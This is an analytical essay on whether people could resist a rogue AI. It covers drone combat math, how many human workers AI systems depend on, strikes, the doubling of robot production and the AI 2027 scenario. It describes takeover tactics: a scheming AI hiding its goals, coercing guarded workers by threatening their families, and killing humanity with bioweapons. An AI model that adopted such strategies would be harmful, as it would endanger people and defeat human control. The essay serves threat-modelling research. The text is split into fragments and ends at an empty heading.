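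Most of Kitchener's soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese. He had superior weapons, but he depended on local men who were willing to use them, as Britain did in India. An AI with autonomous machines would not need willing soldiers.

### What the model leaves out

Lanchester's laws explain why numbers sometimes matter and sometimes don't, but they predict real battles poorly. MacKay finds that they don't fit the detailed records very well, partly because a large battle is often a series of small ones. Some researchers replace the square in the square law with whatever power fits the data, and the best fit varies enormously between battles. One analysis of many battles implies a power of about 0.7. At that power, numbers count for even less than under the linear law, and 100,000 machines would match 10 million people if each machine were worth only 25 people.

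*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) describes the basic model as a fight between two isolated forces without reinforcements. The war in Ukraine does not fit this model, because both armies replace men and machines every day. A side that loses every engagement can keep fighting if its replacements arrive fast enough.

The model also assumes that everyone fights to the end. Real soldiers run away, surrender or change sides, and a government can give up with most of its army intact, as the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan showed. Millions of civilians with rifles would probably scatter long before the machines had killed most of them. Machines don't panic, which gives an AI an advantage that these equations leave out.

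Hiding helps the human side. Lanchester warned that the square law doesn't apply to a small force that has dug in or concealed itself. If the machines have to fire blindly, people can halve their losses by spreading over twice the area. Soldiers in Ukraine now move in very small groups and live underground for this reason. But scattered people find it harder to assemble for an attack, so the AI may keep control of its power stations by making it too dangerous to form crowds.

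It is also hard to say what counts as one machine. A drone that explodes when it hits someone can't match 10,000 people, since it rarely disables more than a few. A better unit would be a launching station with its drones, chargers, computers and supply route. People could disable the station by destroying its chargers or computers or by blocking its supply route, without shooting down any drones.

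### Who gains from cheap drones

Drones are much easier to make than Maxim guns, which the poorer side at Omdurman could not make. Engineers, hobbyists and builders of model aircraft helped start Ukraine's drone effort, according to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2026). *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar* (2023) describes how Ukrainians early in the war used drones costing less than $10,000 to track Russian troops, prepare ambushes and direct artillery. Drones helped Ukraine make up for having fewer soldiers and less artillery than Russia.

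A small number of well-equipped people could make a large difference. MacKay shows that a mixed force's strength is its total numbers multiplied by its average effectiveness. If one in 100 of the 10 million people flew drones, and each of these pilots was worth 100 ordinary fighters, the average effectiveness would almost double. Each of the AI's 100,000 machines would then have to be worth almost 20,000 people under the square law, or almost 200 under the linear law.

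People could also capture machines. The AI would probably lock a captured robot's software or stop communicating with it, so people might not be able to operate it, but its batteries, motors and explosives would still work. Fibre-optic drones could be especially useful to people because they don't need a network that the AI could monitor or shut down.

But Ukraine had a government to buy drones, allies to pay for many of them, and foreign suppliers willing to sell it parts. A population fighting an AI might have none of these. Hobbyists could build thousands of drones from parts already in shops and warehouses, but they could not replace 10 million a year without factories. If the AI controlled ports and payment systems, it could block deliveries of parts to the population while keeping its own supply.

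Drones therefore favour whichever side can keep making them. In an open field in 2026, a few hundred thousand well-supplied machines could probably defeat a much larger number of people with rifles. They would do worse in a city, against people who hid, jammed the machines' radio links and had drones of their own. In both places the machines would still need people to charge, load and repair them, so workers behind the front might be best placed to stop them.

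## How many people AI systems still need

The crews who charge, load and repair Ukraine's drones are a small part of the workforce an AI would need in a war. It would also need people to run the power stations, build the data centres, make the chips and mine the raw materials. In a 2026 debate in Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagreed about how long AI systems will need these people. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI could do without them within ten years. Lee puts the chance of that within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance it will never happen.

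People could use this dependence against a rogue AI by refusing to work, as German workers did against Kapp in 1920. An AI could probably survive such a refusal by the mid-2030s on Cotra's forecast, but probably not until the 2070s on Lee's. People's leverage would shrink well before either date, because an AI that needs only a few thousand people can find them far more easily than one that needs millions.

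### What a self-sufficient AI would have to do

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes testing whether AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died at once. To pass, they would need machines in the right places as well as the ability to use them. An AI that knew how to repair a power station would still fail if people had been doing the repairs and there were no robots on site. Cotra expects companies to close that gap quickly. She writes in *Planned Obsolescence* that the AI industry has few regulations to slow it down, and doubts that adopting AIs that could do the work would take more than a couple of years.

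The AIs would first have to keep their power on. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, the grid and the buildings that house the chips, and replace whatever wore out. The AIs could multiply for a while without new hardware by making their software more efficient, so that each chip could run more copies. To keep multiplying after those gains ran out, they would have to mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers from it, and use lithography machines to print circuits on the wafers with light. They would need new data centres to house the chips and new power stations to run them. They would also have to build and repair the robots that did all this.

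Machines already do parts of this work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026) assessed what robots could do without a human controller or a fixed script.

| Work | What robots could do | What they could not yet do |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations | Inspect boilers and cooling towers from the air | Most repairs |
| Data centres | Plug cables into ports that are easy to reach | Wire the inside of a computer, which no robot had tried |
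| Mining | Haul ore in thousands of self-driving trucks | Many of the other jobs at a mine |
| Construction | Lay bricks, survey and demolish, with a special machine for each | Adapt to a site that changes every day |
| Assembly | Plug connectors into battery packs in a Chinese factory | Put together a shelf without a person to drive the screws |

Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, though they could work for longer. A robot that works 20 hours a day does almost seven hours of human work at a third of human speed, or two hours at a tenth. Rivière and Denain considered speed a smaller problem than transfer, the ability to do a familiar task in a new place or with new objects. Most demonstrations showed a robot doing a task it had trained for in a familiar setting. A repair robot would be of limited use to an AI if it needed retraining for every power station.

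### Hands, repairs and knowledge

Lee thinks today's robots have two serious physical shortcomings, the first of which is their hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up an object without crushing it requires exactly the right force, which people judge with the many touch sensors in their fingers. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so they can't train robots on that information. Other sensors might make up for robots' limited sense of touch, as radar does for self-driving cars that can't see as well as people.

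One of Brooks's fellow sceptics, who designed a set of household tests for robots, has since changed his mind. He had assumed that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but he says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras. Rivière and Denain report that the robot still took about five times as long as a person to use the key, and that the company's robots succeeded about 52 per cent of the time across the tests. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned equipment for them, for example with bigger knobs.

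His other objection, about durability, is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Lee contrasts this with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. A factory can send such a robot back to its maker, but a self-sufficient AI would have to use other robots to repair it. The cost of this in labour is easy to work out:

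share of working time spent on repairs = robot hours per repair ÷ working hours between breakdowns

Suppose each robot works 20 hours a day and breaks down once a week, after 140 hours of work. If a human mechanic could fix it in 10 hours, a robot working at a quarter of human speed would need 40. The robots would then spend 29 per cent of their time repairing each other. If each repair took a human 35 hours, the robots would spend all their time on repairs and produce nothing. But if they broke down only once a year, repairs that take a human 10 hours would take up about 0.5 per cent of the robots' time. These figures leave out the work of making spare parts.

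Six years before the debate, Lee reported from a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunches. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee doesn't think the hardware needed any major breakthrough. Self-driving cars took a similar course. Ten years ago, Waymo's software could handle about 99 per cent of situations, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take. Rodney Brooks argues more generally that making a machine work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than making it work for a few dozen customers.

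In chip factories, the obstacle to replacing people is knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. This is because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine. Cotra replies that companies could train AIs on this knowledge before any conflict, since doing so would be profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting.

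Lee and Cotra also disagreed about how profitable it would be to automate the remaining work. Lee suspects that chip makers have already automated most routine tasks and need people mainly when something goes wrong, so replacing those people might not raise output much. Cotra answers that AI companies want more chips than they can get from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones. If a shortage of experienced staff is holding back new factories, as Lee suggests, automating their expertise would be worth a great deal.

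A strike at a chip factory would do little to stop an AI in the short run, however, because chips that are already installed can work for years. Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency includes indefinite growth, but an AI in a conflict would only have to outlast the people resisting it. Technicians at power stations and data centres would have more immediate leverage than chip makers, because a data centre without electricity stops as soon as its backup power runs out.

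Lee suspects that matching the human body may be like building a mechanical bird, which engineers still can't do even though they can build aircraft. Cotra suggests that very capable AIs might avoid the need for mechanical hands and motors by directing people and robots in a biology laboratory to create tiny machines that copy themselves, perhaps made partly from living material. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

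### Brains and bodies in late 2026

Factories were already making thousands of humanoid robots when Cotra and Lee spoke, but most were not very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because their software is poor. If she is right, people's leverage could fall suddenly, because a developer or a rogue AI could send better software to every existing robot in a day. The hardware problems Lee described would take longer to solve, since someone would have to design and build new machines.

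Results from autumn 2026 mostly support Cotra on this point. Earlier that year, Anthropic found that general-purpose AI models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks by supervising a controller that engineers had already trained. By November, two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had greatly accelerated progress on tests of robot control, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

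Playground tracks the best robot software on five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best software completed at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent between August 2025 and August 2026, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. The benchmarks did not change, so the improvement probably came from better software. General-purpose language models now rank first and second, ahead of any system designed specifically for robots. Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most of the tasks it tests on real robots remain unsolved.

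Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a newer test, in which general-purpose models control a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and can keep only the notes and code it has written. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. A model that does well can at least handle unfamiliar places, as a repair robot would have to.

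In Google DeepMind's tests on real robots, its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model succeeded at closing a toolbox 93 per cent of the time and at taking down a hanging mug 75 per cent of the time, compared with 0 and 29 per cent for an earlier model, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises "human-level dexterity". This overstates the ability of a model that swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52 per cent of the time.

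The model did better on two Mercedes-Benz production lines, in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers with a 96 per cent success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that Google did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line was moving.

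A 96 per cent success rate means 40 failures for every 1,000 brackets, and someone has to deal with them. Longer jobs are less likely to succeed. If a repair has ten steps, each with a 96 per cent chance of success, and the robot can't retry, it will complete the repair about 66 per cent of the time. If each step had a 60 per cent chance, that would fall to less than 1 per cent. Robots can often retry in practice, but it's easier to retry after dropping a bracket than after damaging a transformer.

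Some robot failures that look like poor dexterity are caused by a lack of knowledge. In a simulated contest in October, four leading general-purpose models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and judging space, but lost to it at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. It lifted the pot easily once the testers told it to grip the handles. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay by a researcher at MIT, explains that a language model steering a robot also pauses between commands, because it takes time to think and the internet connection adds to the wait.

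None of these results tests Lee's argument about durability. Simulated robots don't wear out, and success rates don't measure how often a robot needs repair. There is little other evidence, because few humanoids have spent years at hard work. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* explains that companies have bought most of them for research or marketing. Robots' software is improving faster than Lee's forecast implies, but he could still be right about how long their bodies will limit them.

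### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

AI will not take over every part of an industry at once. In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra describes three milestones along the way, based on what would happen to an industry's output if all the people left. Farming today would lose 100 per cent of its output without people, and removing the machines would cut yields by well over 90 per cent. The two losses add up to far more than 100 per cent because most of the output requires both people and machines.

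An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce some output, however little, without human help. It reaches *parity* when losing the AIs would slow it down more than losing the people, though people may still be better at many of the tasks. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached this stage. A person working with a chess program can avoid losing to another program by accepting every suggestion their own program makes, but they then contribute nothing and still use resources such as food.

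Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes the chips, factories and power stations that AIs need. She expects research to reach adequacy within a couple of years. She says it may already have done so without anyone noticing, because nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely do it. Parity could follow about two years later, and supremacy within another year. She expects the resulting AIs to learn physical jobs from much less data than today's AIs need. The main remaining task would be to build enough robots for them.

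For a population on strike, adequacy is the milestone that matters most. If every power worker in a country walked out before the industry reached adequacy, the electricity would fail as soon as something needed human labour. After adequacy, the AI might keep 5 per cent of the supply going, which would be catastrophic for the country but could be plenty for the AI's own servers. Cotra expects every country to depend on a fully automated military by the time AI production reaches supremacy, and thinks AIs could then easily take over the world if they wanted to.

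### From tens of millions to a few thousand

Nobody has counted how many people today's AIs need to keep them running, but Cotra guesses tens of millions. Most of them have jobs such as mining copper or maintaining a power grid that also supplies homes and hospitals, and don't think of themselves as working for AI.

In the debate, Cotra described an intermediate stage in which an AI population needs about a thousand people, who wear head cameras and take instructions from the AI through earpieces. Millions of robots do most of the physical work, and the people do the rest. Lee agrees that AI could run a society through earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he thinks it would need far more people, probably tens of millions. He also hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

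His reason is that the last 1 per cent of the work is scattered across the world. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, and someone else has to crawl under a building to connect it. If the AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, it needs a person there when the robots get stuck. It can't gather a thousand helpers in one town and send them wherever something breaks. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and keep hiring people for the rest, because a simple machine with a human helper is usually cheaper than a humanoid that can do everything.

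If an AI instructed workers through earpieces, strikes would be weaker even if the number of workers stayed the same. Experienced engineers who walk out are hard to replace, but people who only follow spoken instructions are easy to replace because the AI supplies the expertise. Kapp's emergency technicians could not get Berlin working again during the general strike of 1920, but an AI might send soldiers into a power station and talk them through each repair.

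Strikes would become even weaker if AI systems needed fewer people. The table below compares the number needed with the world's working-age population of about five billion. It takes Cotra's guess to mean 20 million people and assumes that the AI doesn't grow.

| Share of the work automated since 2026 | People the AI needs | Share of working-age people | Cost of paying each $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
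| None | 20 million | 1 in 250 | $20 trillion |
| 99% | 200,000 | 1 in 25,000 | $200 billion |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | $2 billion |

If 99.9 per cent of working-age people refused to help the AI at any price, a more complete refusal than any in history, five million people would still be willing. That is a quarter of the workforce an AI would need today, so the refusal would probably succeed. But it is 25 times as many people as the AI would need after automating 99 per cent of the work, and 2,500 times as many as in the last row. The AI could choose the most useful volunteers and make them all rich.

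The AI could also use force if it needed few enough people. A few hundred armed robots might be able to guard 2,000 people in a compound, and the AI could threaten their families, but no army could force 20 million workers across every country to do skilled jobs properly. Cotra thinks a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern once the AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people.

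A small workforce has weaknesses too. If the 2,000 were specialists whom nobody could replace, losing even 50 of them might cripple the AI, so each would have far more power than a striking miner has today. People fighting the AI could try to rescue them or persuade them to sabotage its machines. The AI would be safest if its helpers needed no particular skill and all lived in one place. Earpieces could remove the need for skill, but Lee's scattered jobs would make it hard to keep everyone together. Other people could reach a lone technician at a mine in Chile much more easily than one inside a guarded compound.

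Refusing to work might remain effective for only a short time. Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she expects AI to surpass the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. It could then use human labour to build robots, and within a year or two those robots might be able to make more chips and robots without human help. She thinks this would happen whether or not the AIs had already taken over, because people who still controlled them would want the robots too. The workers building the robots might be well paid and have no reason to think they were giving up the power to strike.

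Cotra also expects a period when nobody can be sure how many people the AIs still need, because humans will be doing odd jobs throughout the industry and it won't be obvious which are essential. She would like researchers to map every stage of AI production and track how many people each stage depends on. A government could measure part of this directly by sending a power station's staff home and timing how long the station kept running.

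## How fast a robot workforce could grow

An AI can't replace its human workers until someone has built enough robots. Even if robots could already do most manual jobs, building 100 million of them might take from a few years to several decades, depending on how quickly factories can multiply and how much of the building the robots can do themselves.

### Robot production today

Factories made roughly 50 million robots in 2025, according to an April 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, but nearly all of them were drones or wheeled machines such as vacuum cleaners.

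| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Output doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The five doubling times average about three years. Humanoid output is growing fastest, but it is easy to double from a very small base. Epoch AI considers the trend for four-legged robots more reliable, because companies buy them for inspection and security work. Chinese manufacturers sell basic four-legged models for about $1,600.

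A sudden need for robots would speed up production. American output of fighter planes was growing by 25 per cent a year before the Second World War and grew 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber output grew more than fourfold a year, but building that industry from almost nothing still took four years. Epoch AI estimates from cases like these that a similar shock could cut the doubling time to between five and eight months for four-legged robots, and to between 10 and 16 months for drones, robotic arms and wheeled robots.

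The first new factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, though an American company could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Drone production would not have to wait for new factories, since Ukraine's producers began in small workshops.

Humanoids also need reducers, which are precise gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, powerful movement. Manufacturers make about three million planetary reducers a year, a type that suits weight-bearing joints, and a typical humanoid needs six. If all of them went into humanoids, that would be enough for 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the output of 2025. Suppliers can expand fairly easily, because reducers don't need the clean rooms or extreme precision of chip-making. Epoch AI thinks they could make four times as many by 2030 on present plans, and 10 to 30 times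 as many if demand soared. But robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers each.

If demand took off at the end of 2027, Epoch AI thinks production of humanoid robots could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. An AI that wanted this many robots would first need all those workers to cooperate. Epoch AI assumes that human engineers and managers are in charge, and mostly leaves out robots that build other robots.

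### Ten doublings

If the number of robots doubles at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the total at any later date:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here N₀ is the number of robots at the start, T is the doubling time, and N(t) is the number after time t. Suppose an AI starts with 100,000 useful robots, roughly the number of humanoids factories may have built by the end of 2026. Reaching 100 million, a 1,000-fold increase, takes about ten doublings because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

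The AI might need far fewer robots. If 20 million people keep today's AIs running, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, 20 million robots could replace them, provided each robot did one person's work. A robot working day and night could do that at a quarter of human speed.

| Doubling time | Time to 20 million robots | Time to 100 million robots | Delay if people destroy nine-tenths of them |
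|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 23 years | 30 years | 10 years |
| 1 year | 7.6 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| 6 months | 3.8 years | 5 years | 20 months |
| 3 months | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 10 months |

The last column assumes that people destroy the same share of the AI's factories as of its robots, and that the AI then rebuilds at the same rate as before. Sabotage that would set the robot workforce back ten years if it doubled every three years would set it back less than a year if it doubled every three months.

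Steady doubling also produces most of the robots late. With a one-year doubling time, the AI has only 3.2 million after five years. It builds the other 97 million in the next five, including half of the total in the final year.

Lee, who doubts that robots will replace people soon, told Asterisk that going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion good robots would take 10 to 20 years. To grow from 100,000 to 100 million in that time, the number of robots would have to double every one to two years. That is close to the estimates of people who expect an explosion in robot numbers. Lee disagrees with them mainly about when robots will be good enough for the doubling to begin.

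### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect robot factories to build more and better robot factories once AI can do most mental work, which could speed up robot production. They make this argument in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. Robot production would grow more slowly than AI software, because copying a program can take minutes, while building a complex factory may take more than a year.

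In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI watches and instructs human workers, much as in Cotra's scenario of people with head cameras and earpieces. They estimate that this could double a typical worker's output, and that better planning could triple a typical firm's. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI move into manual work, which doubles the manual workforce. Multiplying the three gains gives 12, which they round to about ten times today's physical output.

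The stage in which people do the manual work needs no new robots, but it would leave an AI heavily dependent on those workers, because they would be doing the only work it could not do itself.

In the second stage, robots replace those workers. No single robot has to copy itself if a network of factories can make every part of every machine in the network. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the starting doubling time in two ways, and both give about a year.

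Davidson and Hadshar prefer to estimate growth by comparing what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note misprints both figures as billions). If all that value had gone into new factories, manufacturers would have doubled their capacity in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because they think very capable AIs could run the factories two to four times as productively.

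The other method estimates how soon a robot could earn the cost of building another one. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years to account for the rush to build new factories. They then halve that estimate, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries make up part of the robot's price.

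*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation and adds that robots could multiply even faster than they pay for themselves, because investors would rush to lend the money. A short payback time shows that companies would want to build robots quickly, but it is little evidence that they could, because even with unlimited loans they couldn't buy reducers that haven't been made yet.

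The one-year figure is uncertain. The appendix to *The Industrial Explosion* concludes that the first doublings would take "on the order of a few years". Using three years instead of one in the formula above increases the result from ten years to thirty.

The doubling time might also shrink as manufacturers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on cost data from other industries, that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, the first three would take a year each, the next three six months each, the three after that three months each, and the tenth about six weeks. The AI would then reach 100 million robots in 5.4 years instead of ten.

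The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build larger things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. In good conditions, a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that machines might eventually double in days or weeks too. A reader of the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* thinks even this underrates what a superintelligent AI could design. But fruit flies can't build industrial structures such as power stations, as Davidson and Hadshar more or less admit, and nobody has made a machine of this kind.

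### Counting what each industry needs

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, starts from the US government's input-output tables for 2017. These record what each of 402 industries bought from every other, such as the electricity and ore that went into aluminium and the aluminium that went into aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was right to within a couple of percentage points.

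An economy with only two industries shows how the method works. Suppose all equipment consists of identical machines that can work in either a factory or a power station:

- A machine in a factory builds 1.5 new machines a year and uses one unit of power.
- A machine in a power station supplies two units of power.

Every two factory machines therefore need one machine in a power station. An economy with 360 machines grows fastest with 240 in factories and 120 in power stations. The factories build another 360 machines in a year, so the economy doubles. If people took half of the factories' output for their own use, the economy would grow by 50 per cent a year and double in about 20 months.

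Suppose the economy starts with only 40 machines in factories and 320 in power stations. The factories build 60 machines in the first year. If all the new machines go into factories, the total rises from 360 to 420 after one year, 570 after two and 945 after three. The first doubling takes more than two years, and the power supply doesn't grow during that time. The spare power then runs out, and the economy settles into doubling about once a year.

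Binder makes the same calculation for the whole American economy, and finds the fastest rate at which every industry could grow together. Each industry's output has to cover three uses:

output = materials other industries use up + replacements for worn-out equipment + new equipment

Today Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Building far more factories would be pointless, because nobody could staff them. Robots would remove that limit. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives doubling times under different assumptions:

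| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Robots cost $30,000, and factories keep their present hours | 1.2 years |
| The same, with robots and computing ten times as expensive | 2.1 years |
| Robots cost $30,000, and factories run day and night | 11 months |
| The same, with dearer mining and energy, and building delays | 1.2 years |
| The same, with part of the output going to consumers | 2.2 years |
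| Companies redesign production around cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months |

The last row comes from the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder leaves out offices and other things that only human workers need, and assumes a return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less equipment per tonne of steel, which would suit an economy with plenty of robots.

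The third part also casts doubt on the tenfold gain from AI-directed labour. Davidson and Hadshar put the best firms at about three times the average productivity. Binder cites American data in which a factory in the top tenth produces only about 50 per cent more than the average from the same inputs, and expects AI to close about a third of the gap between good and bad factories. Binder's figures would give a much smaller gain, though the two comparisons may not measure quite the same thing.

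Today's economy resembles the badly balanced one in the example, with a lot of housing and retail space but few machine-tool factories. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two more to double again. If factories ran day and night, there would be more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Many people might move into factory jobs during the early boom, so a strike then could do a lot of damage.

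### Energy, chips and customers

Oil is the resource most likely to run short. Binder calculates that building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's reserves. An all-electric economy would double in about 1.5 years with solar panels and batteries, or 1.4 with nuclear power, not counting construction delays. A reader of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed that four hours is not enough and that batteries can be expensive.

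Metals seem less of a problem. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent, so miners have to dig up more rock for each tonne of metal. But mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

Another reader thought advanced computer chips could be the main bottleneck, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder doubted this, since chips would make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but had not investigated it in detail. A part that accounts for a small share of the cost can still delay everything else, as reducers could for humanoids.

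In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue more broadly that "weak links" restrain explosive growth. If production needs many different tasks, the ones machines do badly limit total output, however cheap the others become. Binder answers that workers who lose their jobs elsewhere could do the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. This is encouraging for people facing a rogue AI, because the AI would still need human workers throughout that growth, which amounts to a little over four doublings.

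A rogue AI would not need customers to grow on this scale, because it would be building robots and power stations for itself. One reader doubted that there would be enough demand in a human economy, asking who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that governments could use the output for an arms race, which has no natural limit.

These calculations show how fast an automated economy could grow if its owners put almost everything into growth. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*), thinks they show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

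### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, imagines an even faster start. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops Agent-5, an AI that secretly pursues its own goals. At the end of 2027 people could probably still switch it off, so it avoids open conflict and makes itself indispensable to politicians and generals. By mid-2028 the public is using it too.

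The American and Chinese governments then open special economic zones where AIs can build robots without the usual permits. OpenBrain converts car factories, and production climbs towards a million robots a month. In 2030, with robots able to run the economy, a joint successor to the American and Chinese AIs kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

A million robots a month is 12 million a year, slightly above Epoch AI's plausible range for humanoids at the end of 2030. The scenario reaches that rate sooner, though its total also includes vehicles and factory machines. The special economic zones matter because they remove the delays that make Western factories take two years to build.

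In the scenario, people lose control before most of the robots exist. They build the robots because they trust the AI's advice, as the winning side in Kokotajlo's account trusts its AI advisers. The AI can do without people only once it has enough robots. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives 2030 as the earliest date for this, because by then the AI could have automated enough of the economy to survive alone.

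The scenario roughly follows the timing its authors considered the single most likely, but they thought human-level AI would probably take longer. Their median dates for it ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to the footnotes of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecasts both later and earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

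*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimated that events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. If the whole scenario ran at 75 per cent, the events of 2030 would happen in 2031 or 2032. But the comparison relies largely on measures such as AI's effect on programming speed and AI companies' revenue, and doesn't test whether anyone could make a million robots a month. The August forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

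### Voters and building permits

Many American voters want to slow the construction of data centres, which an AI would need to run its robots. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centres in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (2026) on the election site Ballotpedia. Five places banned data centres outright, 12 passed partial bans, and three in Maine stopped construction for six months. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a plan to review such projects more closely.

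Few of these voters were thinking about a war with AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among their concerns. Nine of the 40 votes were non-binding, and several others each concerned a single site, so a company that loses one of those can still build in the next county.

Binder expects the same to happen between states and countries, because any place that allowed automated factories would soon be much richer than its neighbours. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in an industrial explosion. One likely reason is that they can build without asking local voters.

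Rules that made every factory and power station slower to build could delay the growth of a robot workforce far more than a short moratorium, because they would lengthen every doubling. A six-month moratorium at the start would delay the hundred-millionth robot by six months. If the rules raised the doubling time from one year to two, reaching 100 million robots would take 20 years instead of ten. They would have to apply almost everywhere, and officials would have to be willing and able to enforce them. Enforcement would be much easier against a company with 100,000 robots than against an AI with 50 million.

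## Cutting off power and networks

People could weaken an AI that already controls robots and institutions by cutting off electricity and network connections to its data centres, whereas keeping it from getting new data centres would only slow its growth. But people depend on the same grid and networks, so cutting them off helps people only if it weakens the AI more, or sooner, than it weakens them.

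### Spain and Portugal without electricity

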